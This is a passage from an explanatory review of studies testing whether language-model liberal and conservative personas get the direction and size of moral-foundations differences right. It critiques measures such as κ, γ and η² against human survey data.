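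### Representative answers and κ

Bordalo and colleagues trace the exaggeration to a mental shortcut that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the representativeness heuristic. People asked about a group think first of the traits that set it apart, and so overestimate how common those traits are. They measure how representative a trait is with a likelihood ratio, the share of the group that has the trait divided by the share of a comparison group that has it. About 10 percent of Irish people have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide, so the ratio is above 5. Red hair is therefore highly representative of the Irish, although about nine in ten don't have it.

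An answer on a questionnaire can be representative in the same way. Bordalo and colleagues give two examples from the MFQ, on a scale from 1 to 6. For the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being, the most representative conservative answer, "strongly disagree", was also the most common one, and people's estimate of the conservative average was only 0.09 points off. On the relevance of caring for someone weak or vulnerable, the most representative conservative answers were low, but most conservatives did not give them. People guessed that the conservative average was 3.15, when it was actually 4.21.

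These examples are only illustrations, but an experiment with cartoon figures gives causal evidence that people's memory of a group depends on the group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 participants a group of 25 girls and a group of 25 boys for 15 seconds. The girls always wore 13 shirts of one colour, say purple, and 12 of another, say green. Some participants saw boys in the same mixture, while others saw boys in 13 purple shirts and 12 blue ones, so that each group had a distinctive colour. The share of participants who wrongly remembered the less frequent colour as the most common was 35 percent when the mixtures matched and 46 percent when they differed. A persona might likewise depend on whether the prompt mentions the opposing group, so researchers should keep this constant when they compare models with people.

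Jeoung and colleagues use the likelihood ratio to define another measure, κ (kappa). They find the answer with the highest ratio of simulated Republicans to simulated Democrats, and divide that ratio by the share of Republicans who give the answer:

κ = highest likelihood ratio in the model's answers ÷ share of Republicans giving that answer

A high κ is meant to indicate that the model relies heavily on an answer that is distinctive of Republicans but uncommon among them. The ratio is undefined if the simulated Democrats never give the answer, because its denominator is then zero. Jeoung and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary response to every answer option.

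Suppose a model answers 6 on a seven-point scale in all 20 runs as a Republican, and never as a Democrat. After the correction it has 21 such answers out of 27 as a Republican and 1 out of 27 as a Democrat, so the ratio is 21. If 10 percent of real Republicans answer 6, κ is 210. With 100 runs and the same pattern of answers, the ratio would be 101 and κ would be 1,010, although the model's behaviour had not changed. κ would also be the same whether the simulated Democrats always answered 5 or always answered 1, because it mostly measures how little the two sets of answers overlap, not how far apart they are. A model that repeats the same answers will therefore score high even if its averages are right. A faithful simulation has no fixed value of κ, so a model's κ can be interpreted only by comparing it with one calculated from real people's answers.

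### Squared error and standardized differences

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between simulated and real scores. Applied to the two group averages, it equals the square of the level shift plus the square of half the error in the gap. For people's answers on the relevance of harm, that is 0.60² + 0.37², or about 0.50, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the level shift. Correcting a model's level shift could therefore greatly reduce its squared error without reducing its exaggeration of the gap.

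Researchers also measure how far each simulated answer is from the answer of the particular person the prompt describes. These errors are large even when a model represents the group perfectly, because the group's members differ. If conservatives' answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that gives every conservative the true conservative average has a mean squared error of 1. A model that draws its answers at random from those of real conservatives has a mean squared error of 2, although only this model reproduces the spread within the group. Rewarding accuracy about individuals can therefore favour simulations in which everyone in a group gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues partly address this by also scoring the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. They compare all these scores with those of simple statistical predictions from demographic data.

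Researchers can compare studies that use different scales by standardizing the gap, as an effect size does, but the result depends heavily on which standard deviation they divide by. In the wrong-spread example, dividing the correct gap of 0.57 by the model's own standard deviation of 0.2 gives 2.85, five times the human value. Dividing both gaps by the human standard deviation avoids this.

### The share of variance explained by group

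Chen and colleagues measure stereotyping mainly by η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer. They subtract the human η² from the model's, so a positive result means that group membership explains more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the human ones.

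For two groups of equal size, each average lies half the gap from the overall average, so the share is:

η² = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ [(gap ÷ 2)² + (within-group standard deviation)²]

When the liberal and conservative averages differ by 0.57 and the standard deviation within each group is 1, group membership explains 7.5 percent of the variance. Doubling the gap raises this to about 25 percent. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.2 instead raises it to 67 percent, even though both averages are still correct.

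The next table applies several measures to the invented examples.

| | Exaggeration factor | γ from conservatives alone | Squared error of the two averages | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 1 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 7.5% |
| Wrong gap | 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 25% |
| One group misplaced | 2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 25% |
| Wrong spread | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage that their measure, η², takes in the whole spread of answers. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model assumes that identity determines people's answers, since a simulation in which all conservatives agree is a kind of caricature. But η² cannot distinguish this from a caricature in which conservatives are too far from liberals. Neither can their second measure, Cramér's V, which treats the answers as unordered categories. If all simulated liberals answer 3 and all simulated conservatives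 answer 4, both measures reach their maximum of 1, although the groups are only one point apart.

A small sample can also inflate the share of variance that group membership appears to explain. If 100 answers come from seven groups that do not differ, group membership will still appear to explain about 6 percent of the variance on average. Chen and colleagues calculate the human shares from thousands of people, which makes this effect negligible, but they calculate the model's shares from about 100 simulated respondents per question. A small excess in the model's share could therefore be due to chance.

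The spread of a model's answers also depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Jeoung and colleagues ran GPT-4 ten times at each of four temperatures. Between the lowest and the highest, the standard deviation rose from 0 to 11 percent of the average answer, while the distance between the simulated and real Republican averages stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 points. Raising the temperature can therefore make η² and κ look better without correcting the gap between simulated and real averages. A study that reports both groups' averages and standard deviations, for the model and for people, lets readers tell which error the model made.

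### Which real people to compare with

All these measures also depend on the human data. People's predictions in the 2012 experiment give an exaggeration factor of 2.0 when compared with the website's own visitors and 3.3 when compared with the national survey. A model's exaggeration factor would be uncertain for the same reason. Chen and colleagues compare their model with the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. Weighting the respondents to match the population changed the human share of variance explained by at most 0.007. That is reassuring for a survey designed to sample the whole country, but weighting might do much less to correct a sample of people who chose to visit a psychology website.

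The age of the data matters because political groups change. For political issues, Jeoung and colleagues use the American National Election Studies, a survey series that began in 1948, and pool the answers from different years. Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues over that time, so the pooled gap is probably smaller than today's, and a model that described present-day partisans accurately would appear to exaggerate. Chen and colleagues use only surveys from 2016 to 2024, which also makes it somewhat less likely that the models had seen the results in training.

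Party also differs from ideology. Some Democrats call themselves moderate or conservative, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans may not match the gap between liberals and conservatives. For the MFQ, Jeoung and colleagues use responses from 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans in earlier studies. These are a suitable standard for a prompt that names a party, but less suitable for "You are a conservative". The dataset also lacks people's predictions about the two parties, so it can show whether a model exaggerates but not whether it exaggerates more than people do.

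The election surveys do contain such predictions, but they ask respondents to place "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" on a scale. Bordalo and colleagues compare the answers with the views of people who call themselves liberal or conservative, and Jeoung and colleagues compare them with the views of each party's supporters. A respondent may reasonably take the question to be about the party's leaders or its platform. If the leaders or platforms are further apart than the voters, someone who placed both parties correctly would still count as exaggerating, and so would a model given the same question.

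## Do liberal and conservative personas get the direction of the differences right?

Liberal and conservative personas mostly get the direction of the differences right. Models give more weight to harm and fairness when prompted to be liberal, and more to loyalty, authority and purity when prompted to be conservative. The pattern appears in both models' written arguments and their ratings. It also appears in reverse, when researchers give a model moral commitments and measure its politics. But a model could get the directions right from a one-sentence summary of moral foundations theory.

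### Moral words in the models' arguments

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) reports one of the first tests, which used written justifications rather than a questionnaire. Simmons gave the model a description of something a person had done, a political identity and a verdict, and had it justify the verdict. For example, a model might have to explain "as a liberal" why an act was immoral, in about 50 words.

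He took 2,000 scenarios from Moral Stories, a collection of short stories in which a character follows or breaks a social norm, and 1,000 from ETHICS, a set of one- or two-sentence descriptions written by crowd workers. He paired each scenario with every combination of the two identities and two verdicts, which made 12,000 prompts. He gave these to three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families and to OPT-30B, an open model from Meta with 30 billion parameters.

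Simmons scored the texts with three moral foundations dictionaries, each of which links between 324 and 3,270 words or word stems to the foundations. For each text, he divided the score for each foundation by the total for all five. If 4 of the 10 moral words in a liberal text and 3 of the 10 in the matching conservative text concern harm, the difference is 10 percentage points.

Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries give 60 average differences. Of these, 49 went in the direction the theory predicts, and the other 11 were all smaller than one point. Getting 49 out of 60 is well above chance, but the results are not independent, because the three dictionaries score the same texts and the five shares in a text must add up to 100 percent. If a liberal prompt only adds words about harm, the shares for loyalty, authority and purity fall, even though the number of words about them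 stays the same.

Simmons also tried five wordings of the prompt. The differences on harm and authority went in the expected direction with every wording and every dictionary, and the differences on fairness did in 13 of the 15 combinations of wording and dictionary. Purity was less consistent. For loyalty, the direction depended on the dictionary. By one dictionary, the liberal texts contained more loyalty words than the conservative texts with all five wordings, but by another they contained fewer or equally many. Loyalty is also the foundation on which real liberals and conservatives differ least.

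Larger models tended to show the pattern more strongly, but the evidence that size was the cause is weak. The correlation between the number of parameters and the strength of the pattern was 0.69 among five OPT models, but only 0.23 among four GPT-3 models. It rose to 0.84 when Simmons added two GPT-3.5 models, which were the same size as the largest GPT-3 model but trained differently. Simmons acknowledges that size cannot be the only factor.

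Word counts measure vocabulary, which is only loosely related to moral judgement. Simmons combined the words for virtues and vices, so "rebellion" counts towards authority just as "obedience" does, and a liberal text critical of deference to authority could score high on authority. The prompts also gave the model the verdict, so the experiment cannot show whether a conservative persona would have condemned different acts.

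Simmons did not compare the generated texts with arguments that real liberals and conservatives had written about the same scenarios. He compared them with the theory's prediction, and he notes that a 2020 study by Jeremy Frimer only partly replicated the original finding about people's moral language, with smaller effects. His one comparison with people did not involve politics. On 170 everyday situations, a GPT-3.5 model's use of moral words was further from the human consensus than an individual person's typically was.

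Early studies that gave GPT models the MFQ showed that a persona can shift a model's answers in the right direction without bringing them close to those of the group it is meant to simulate. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), a liberal prompt led GPT-3 to give more weight to the harm and fairness foundations, as liberals do, but a conservative prompt made its answers fit real conservatives worse than no prompt did. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), a GPT model's answers were closer to those of real conservatives than to those of real liberals, even in runs where it described itself as liberal.

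### Personas as judges of everyday quarrels

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used newer models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) and asked them for their own verdicts on 131 dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases in which equal numbers of readers had blamed the poster and the other people involved.

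They made biographical personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, then drew 500 at random from the more than 10,000 possible combinations. Each persona judged the conflict as an outside observer, gave its reasons in about 250 words, and rated who was to blame from 1 (the author) to 5 (the others).

Ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least, and authoritarian-right ones blamed the author most. Liu and colleagues also rated how much weight each persona gave to the five foundations and to a sixth, liberty. Ideology again produced the clearest pattern. Conservative personas favoured the binding foundations, and liberal ones favoured harm and fairness. Age, country and social class often made no statistically significant difference.

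In three of the four models, every group of personas also blamed the author more than the human readers did, whose votes were evenly split. Even without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and Claude 2.63, both below the human midpoint of 3. Qwen more often blamed the other people involved. Some of this depends on the form of the question. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options, Llama's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05, while GPT-4o's fell only from 2.72 to 2.59.

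The prompts made the political pattern easy to produce. They labelled ideologies as libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left and authoritarian right, rather than as "liberal" and "conservative". Even with little knowledge of conservatives, a model can infer from the label "authoritarian right" that the person values authority. The instructions also told the model to reflect every aspect of its identity, which encourages it to use the label.

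The personality descriptions also mention political views. The profile for high openness to experience includes the words "your views are liberal", and the one for low openness describes someone with conservative views. Random sampling should have spread these profiles evenly across the four ideologies, so they probably did little to distort the average effect of ideology. But some of the apparent effect of openness may be an effect of politics.

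The dilemmas are real, but the dataset does not record the readers' politics, so Liu and colleagues could not check whether conservative readers blamed the people who wrote the dilemmas more than liberal readers did. They instead compared their results with published findings, including the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. The personas agree with those findings, but the experiment cannot show whether they judge these dilemmas as real liberals and conservatives would.

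### From moral commitments to politics

If a model links conservatism with authority, giving it a commitment to authority should also make its politics more conservative. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2. They conditioned each model to agree or disagree with the MFQ items for one moral foundation, then had it answer the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

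The table shows how far the average model moved when it endorsed a foundation instead of rejecting it. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards the authoritarian end. In the first two columns of results, the model answered for itself. In the third, it predicted the answers of someone with those moral views. In the fourth, it acted as a political strategist and chose the answers most likely to attract such a voter.

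| Foundation | Economic axis, own answers | Social axis, own answers | Social axis, predicted answers | Social axis, appeal to a voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −5.76 | −3.67 | −4.94 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −4.82 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 6.64 | 8.34 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 7.53 | 9.28 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 5.31 | 7.09 |

On average, all the shifts were in the expected direction. Endorsing the harm and fairness foundations moved the models to the left and towards the libertarian end, and endorsing the binding foundations moved them the other way, mainly on the social axis. The effects were less consistent across individual models. When the models answered for themselves, endorsing authority moved eleven of the twelve towards the authoritarian end and none away from it, but at least three did not become more libertarian when they endorsed the harm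 foundation.

On the social axis, the shifts were larger when the models predicted another person's answers than when they gave their own, and largest when they tried to win a vote. How strongly a model connects morality with politics can therefore depend on whether the prompt asks for its own answers or a prediction of someone else's.

The distances in the table are not comparable with the gap between real liberals and conservatives. Disagreeing with every harm item means rejecting compassion for people who suffer, which real conservatives do not do.

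Yuan and colleagues also recruited 100 people, but only to test two general approaches to ethics: utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. For each approach, they compared 30 people who mostly endorsed it with 30 who mostly rejected it. Those who endorsed utilitarianism were 0.77 points further to the economic right and 1.86 points more authoritarian. Those who endorsed deontology were 1.34 points further left and 1.52 points more libertarian. The models' scores shifted in the same direction in all four cases.

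These links are less familiar than the one between authority and conservatism, so they would be harder for a model to copy from a textbook. But the human groups were small, and the dilemma experiments described earlier found liberals, not conservatives, more sensitive to consequences. The check also does not test the five foundations.

### Could the models be reciting the theory?

Yuan and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt, which left out the questionnaire's items and told the model only that it strongly endorsed or rejected "the moral foundation of" harm, fairness or one of the others. The average shifts went in the same directions as with the longer prompt for all five foundations.

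We would expect this if the models were drawing on descriptions of moral foundations theory. The theory's account of liberals and conservatives appears in research papers, in Haidt's popular book *The Righteous Mind*, and in summaries that are easy to find online. A model that had learned only such a summary could get every direction right without knowing anything else about how either group answers.

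A model that picked each direction at random would get all five right one time in 32. Getting all five right is therefore decent evidence that a model has some information about the two groups, but not that the information is accurate. Participants in the 2012 experiment also got every direction right, but they exaggerated the gap between the groups.

Models may also have memorized the questionnaires themselves. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports tests of 21 models on four widely used psychological inventories. The models could reproduce items accurately, identify how the inventories were scored, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. The MFQ's items and scoring key are also public. A model that has memorized both the key and the usual conservative profile could choose answers that produce that profile when a prompt calls it a conservative.

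New test material can rule out some of this. Simmons's models could not have recalled answers to the MFQ, because he never gave them its items. They could still have applied the theory to a new scenario by inferring that a conservative should mention authority. Rewording the MFQ would have the same limitation. If a persona's profile changed with the wording, that would suggest the model had memorised the original items, but a stable profile would not show where the model's knowledge came from.

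*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) provides evidence that personas draw on more than the theory. Kozlowski and colleagues examined how eight open models represent words internally. A model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in space. They used pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard, to define 33 directions in that space. They then measured how closely each direction lined up with every other under a liberal Democratic persona and a conservative Republican one, and recorded the differences between the two personas.

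They then made the same comparison between simple word models trained on liberal texts and others trained on conservative texts, including partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails. The two sets of differences had an average correlation of 0.64. With the conservative persona, for example, "hard" moved closer to "good" and "strong". None of the five foundations contrasts soft with hard, so a summary of the theory probably could not have produced the whole pattern. The models seem to have learned something from how partisans write.

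Average voters, however, don't write campaign emails or host political podcasts. A persona that resembles this material could get the direction of the moral differences right and still overstate their size. A correlation would not reveal this, because it stays the same if every difference triples.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested the personas on 300 newly compiled statements about controversial actions, on topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. They trained three classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether an ordinary action was morally acceptable, and applied them to the controversial actions. For actions that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent with the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent with the conservative one.

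Memorised questionnaire answers cannot explain that result, but the parties' positions on guns and abortion are even better known than moral foundations theory. The expectations about which side would endorse each action came from another language model, GPT-5-mini, and no liberals or conservatives rated the statements.

A more demanding test would simulate people whom the theory describes badly, such as the Black and Hispanic Americans with little interest in politics whom Kivikangas mentions. A model that had learned how this group actually answers would show no difference between the group's liberals and conservatives, while a model that applies the theory to everyone would give them the usual liberal and conservative profiles.

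## Do the personas overstate the size of the differences?

In most tests, language models exaggerate the gap between the two political camps, making it about 1.5 to 3.5 times its real size. The most detailed results come from Jeoung and colleagues, who compared six models with real Democrats and Republicans on the MFQ and on ten policy questions. However, they asked the models to predict each party's answers and never told a model to be a Democrat or a Republican. Studies that did use personas also found exaggeration, but on other questions.

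### What the models had to predict

The six models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini Pro from Google, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) from Meta, and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) from Alibaba. Jeoung and colleagues put each question to the models 20 times. Their human MFQ data covered 919 people, but they left out the 203 who supported neither party. The policy questions came from the American National Election Studies (ANES). In one, respondents place themselves on a scale from 1 (a government health insurance plan) to 7 (private insurance). They are then asked to place each party on the same scale, and the models answered this second question.

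The MFQ prompts also asked for second-order answers. In the relevance part, the models rated how much each consideration matters when "the Republicans" or "the Democrats" decide whether something is right or wrong. In the judgements part, they predicted how far the party would agree with each statement. A model told to be a Republican might answer less extremely, as the models tested by Yuan and colleagues did on the social axis when they answered for themselves. "The Republicans" could also mean either the party's leaders or its voters, as could "the Republican Party" in the election survey.

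The MFQ prompts have two other weaknesses. Jeoung and colleagues wanted high numbers to mean a more Republican answer on every foundation, so they reversed the scale for harm and fairness, making 1 "extremely relevant" and 6 "not at all relevant". A small model could easily misapply the reversed scale. The second weakness is that the prompts printed in their appendix list the item about people being treated differently under both harm and fairness. Under harm, it replaces the original item about emotional suffering. If the experiment used the prompts as printed, one of the six harm items measured fairness.

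### The gap on policy questions

The next table gives γ, the strength of exaggeration in the kernel-of-truth equation. Jeoung and colleagues calculated it from the answers about Republicans. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the ten policy questions or the five foundations. Because γ for one party can reflect a level shift rather than exaggeration, the table also gives the exaggeration factor, calculated from the average answers and errors in the paper. The paper does not give average policy answers for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

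| | γ, policy | Exaggeration factor, policy | γ, MFQ | Exaggeration factor, MFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's predictions | 0.44 (1.16) | 1.4 | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 0.86 (1.74) | 2.0 | 0.02 (0.54) | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 0.59 (2.19) | – | −0.33 (2.18) | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 3.2 | 0.27 (0.50) | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 3.0 | 0.60 (1.13) | 2.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 3.4 | 0.45 (0.67) | 2.6 |
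| Qwen2.5 | 0.76 (1.75) | – | 0.90 (0.51) | 2.8 |

On the policy questions, every model had a higher γ than the survey's human respondents. GPT-4 predicted a wider gap than people did on all ten questions, and GPT-3.5 did on nine. Gemini did so on all nine that it answered, and refused to answer the one about where the parties stood on government aid to Black Americans.

Jeoung and colleagues write that every model's predicted gaps were consistently larger than the real ones, but Llama 2's were smaller on two questions. On one of these, about the rights of people accused of crimes, it put both parties at 4, although their supporters differed by about half a point.

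People were more accurate on most questions than their average of 0.44 suggests, because a single question raises it sharply. On whether women should have an equal role with men or stay in the home, real Democrats and Republicans differed by only 0.27 points, but people placed Republicans about 0.9 points too far towards the home end of the scale. Dividing that error by such a small gap gives a γ of 3.26. Without this question, the human average falls to 0.13, while GPT-4's rises to about 1.0.

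The same question shows how old survey data can make a model look wrong. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 all put Democrats at 1, the most egalitarian answer, in every run. Real Democrats averaged 2.56, but that average includes answers from decades ago, when more people thought a woman's place was in the home, so the models may have described today's party fairly well.

Dates are unlikely to explain everything. When asked about liberal-conservative position, government services and health insurance, GPT-4 put the Democrats at 2 and the Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs. Democrats' real averages on these questions were between 3.1 and 3.5, and Republicans' were between 4.7 and 5.1. GPT-4 seems to have given a standard answer to partisan questions, one step in from each end of the scale, whether the parties' supporters were 1.55 or 1.80 points apart. Gemini overstated the difference even more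 on abortion. It chose "always" for the Democrats and "never" for the Republicans every time, which is the widest gap the four-point scale allows, although the real gap was half a point.

Such standard answers also weaken the paper's evidence about why models exaggerate. Jeoung and colleagues argue that models, like people, rely on the representativeness heuristic, and so exaggerate most when a group's most distinctive answer is not its most common one. They compare two questions on which the most distinctive Republican answer was 6. This was also the most common answer on the liberal–conservative scale, but on defence spending the most common was 4. GPT-4 overshot the Republican average by 0.89 points on the liberal–conservative scale and by 1.36 on defence spending, which fits their argument. But its average answers were 6.00 and 6.05. It overshot more on defence mainly because real Republicans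 had a lower average there, so a model that answered 6 to everything would have produced almost the same result.

Training might be another cause. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its replies. Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 with the base version, which lacks this extra training. About 40 percent of the answers agreed, and the chat version tended to be more extreme about Republicans. Its exaggeration factor on the policy questions was 2.0, compared with about 1.5 for the base version. But the comparison is too noisy to show that the extra training caused the difference. The standard deviations suggest that some of the base version's averages rest on only two or three usable answers, and on urban unrest it placed Democrats to the right of Republicans.

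### The gap on each moral foundation

The models exaggerated less on the MFQ than on policy, but all six predicted too wide a gap overall. The real gap between Democrats and Republicans averaged about 0.55 points on the scale from 1 to 6, while the models' gaps averaged between 0.9 and 1.55. The models therefore overstated the gap by factors of 1.6 to 2.8, which overlap with the factors of 2.0 and 3.3 for people in the 2012 experiment, though that experiment used different human data. The ranking of the models means little, because the standard deviations of γ are large for an average of only five foundations.

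The next table shows the gaps, in points, for the four models whose averages the paper reports. All are in the expected direction.

| Foundation | Real gap | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Fairness | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.73 |
| Loyalty | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Authority | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 1.95 |
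| Purity | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.15 |

The models overstated the gap between liberals and conservatives least on purity, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, although the real gap is widest there. They overstated it most on fairness, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.8. On authority, they overstated it by a factor of 1.8 to 3.1. On harm, GPT-3.5 predicted too small a gap, while the other three models predicted one at least 2.5 times the real size.

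Jeoung and colleagues describe the pattern differently, reporting notable exaggeration on loyalty and authority but little distortion on harm and purity. They are describing the answers about Republicans. The four models in the table placed Republicans within 0.2 points of their real average on harm, but Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini rated Democrats' concern about harm 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than real Democrats did.

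The opposite mistake, overstating how much the model exaggerates the gap, is possible on loyalty. GPT-4 overestimated how much Republicans care about loyalty by 1.07 points, which gives a γ of 2.14. If it had underestimated Democrats' concern by as much, the gap would have been about five times its real size. But it overestimated Democrats' concern too, by 0.73 points, so most of the error was common to both parties and the gap was only 1.7 times its real size.

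Llama 3 has the only negative γ on the MFQ, which alone suggests that it makes Republicans too similar to Democrats, but the direction of the error varied by foundation. It underestimated Republicans' concern for all five foundations. It also underestimated Democrats' concern for loyalty, authority and purity, so the combined gap on those three was somewhat too narrow. On harm and fairness, it overestimated Democrats' concern, which made the combined gap at least four times too wide. The scale was reversed for these two foundations, so some of the error may come from confusion about what the numbers meant.

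### Do warnings and second thoughts help?

People who notice that they are relying on a heuristic can sometimes correct their judgement. Jeoung and colleagues therefore tried three changes to the prompt. The first warned the model about the representativeness heuristic before the question. The second asked it to give reasons for its answer. The third explained the heuristic, showed the model its first answer and asked it to revise that answer. They measured the results with κ, which is meant to show how much a model relies on distinctive but uncommon answers. The table gives the values for the MFQ, where the human data had a κ of 23.3.

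| | No remedy | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 191.6 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.7 | 29.4 | 36.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | 157.4 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.6 | 43.4 | 51.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 10.0 |

Some of the reductions are large. For example, GPT-4's κ fell from 157 to 18 after revision, which is below the human value. But in Jeoung and colleagues' results, a remedy sometimes raised κ, although they write that κ was consistently highest without one. On the MFQ, asking for reasons slightly raised κ for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On the policy questions, the warning raised Llama 3's κ from 10.8 to 16.9.

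A model with a low κ can still give inaccurate answers. Without any remedy, Qwen2.5's κ on the MFQ was lower than the human value, so it needed no correction by that measure. But the model had the highest γ of the six and the widest gap, which needed the most correction.

Much of GPT-4's improvement may also come from a change in the number of runs, which affects κ even when a model's answers stay the same. If the answers for the two parties never overlap, 20 identical runs produce a likelihood ratio of 21 and five produce a ratio of 6, so κ falls by a factor of 3.5. When Jeoung and colleagues asked GPT-4 for reasons, its κ fell by exactly that factor on five of the ten policy questions.

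We can check this explanation against the liberal–conservative question. GPT-4 always answered 6 for the Republicans, and 37 percent of real Republicans choose 6. Dividing 21 by 0.37 gives about 57, which is GPT-4's κ without a remedy. Dividing 6 by 0.37 gives about 16, its κ with the warning or the request for reasons. Five runs with unchanged answers would therefore fit the numbers almost perfectly, though this is an inference, because the paper mentions only 20 runs. On the MFQ, the same drop from 20 runs to five would reduce GPT-4's κ from 157 to 45, close to the reported 48 and 49 for these two remedies.

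Revision seems to have changed GPT-4's answers, since 18 is well below 45, but that doesn't show that it improved them. On the liberal–conservative question, GPT-4's κ after revision was 23.9, the value we would expect if the model answered 5 for the Republicans in all five runs, because about 25 percent of real Republicans choose 5. The real Republican average was 5.11, so the revised answer was probably much more accurate than the original 6. Yet its κ was higher than the 16 GPT-4 scored with the other two remedies, because fewer Republicans choose 5 than 6.

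Jeoung and colleagues do not report the average answers after the remedies. Those averages would show whether the gap narrowed and, if so, whether it reached the right size or collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that some prompts lower κ, but not whether any of them reduce exaggeration.

### Political personas in the Moral Machine

*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested first-order answers. The Moral Machine is an online experiment, published by Awad and colleagues in 2018, in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not save everyone. Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 such dilemmas and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). They used label personas, such as "You are a conservative person", followed by an instruction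 to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities.

The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions, including the number of characters, their age, their social status and whether they are people or pets. The score on each dimension ranges from −1 to 1 and is the probability of sparing one kind of character minus the probability of sparing the other. Kim and colleagues calculate the distance between two personas by squaring the difference between their scores on each dimension, adding the squares and taking the square root. Real conservatives and progressives are 0.12 apart, the same distance as two groups that differed by 0.04 on every dimension. The table shows the distance between each pair of groups.

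| Groups compared | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Western and Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Less and more educated | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Not religious and very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
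| Higher and lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Among people, age made the most difference and politics made little. For GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, politics made by far the most difference. The distance between the liberal and conservative personas was four times the human distance for GPT-4o and nearly seven times for GPT-3.5. The models did not enlarge every difference between groups, however, since GPT-4o made older and younger people far too similar.

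GPT-4o's political personas differed most on social status. The conservative persona favoured sparing people of higher status, and the progressive persona favoured sparing people of lower status. All the real groups, including progressives, were on average more likely to spare the person of higher status. The model seems to have applied the familiar idea that the left sides with people who have less.

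The personas also shared errors, which the distance between them doesn't measure. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's conservative persona was 0.90 from conservatives and its progressive persona was 1.16 from progressives. Both personas were much further from their own groups than the two groups were from each other. Without a persona, GPT-4o was 0.85 from the average participant, closer than either persona was to its own group.

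The Llama 2 result is much less reliable than those for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. With the conservative persona, Llama 2 refused or failed to choose in about 93 percent of the dilemmas. If the roughly 700 remaining answers were spread evenly over the nine dimensions, each would have about 80. The distance can never be negative, so random errors in the scores add up instead of cancelling out. With so few answers, chance alone could produce a distance of around 0.3. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 don't have this problem because they answered more than 90 percent of the dilemmas with either political persona.

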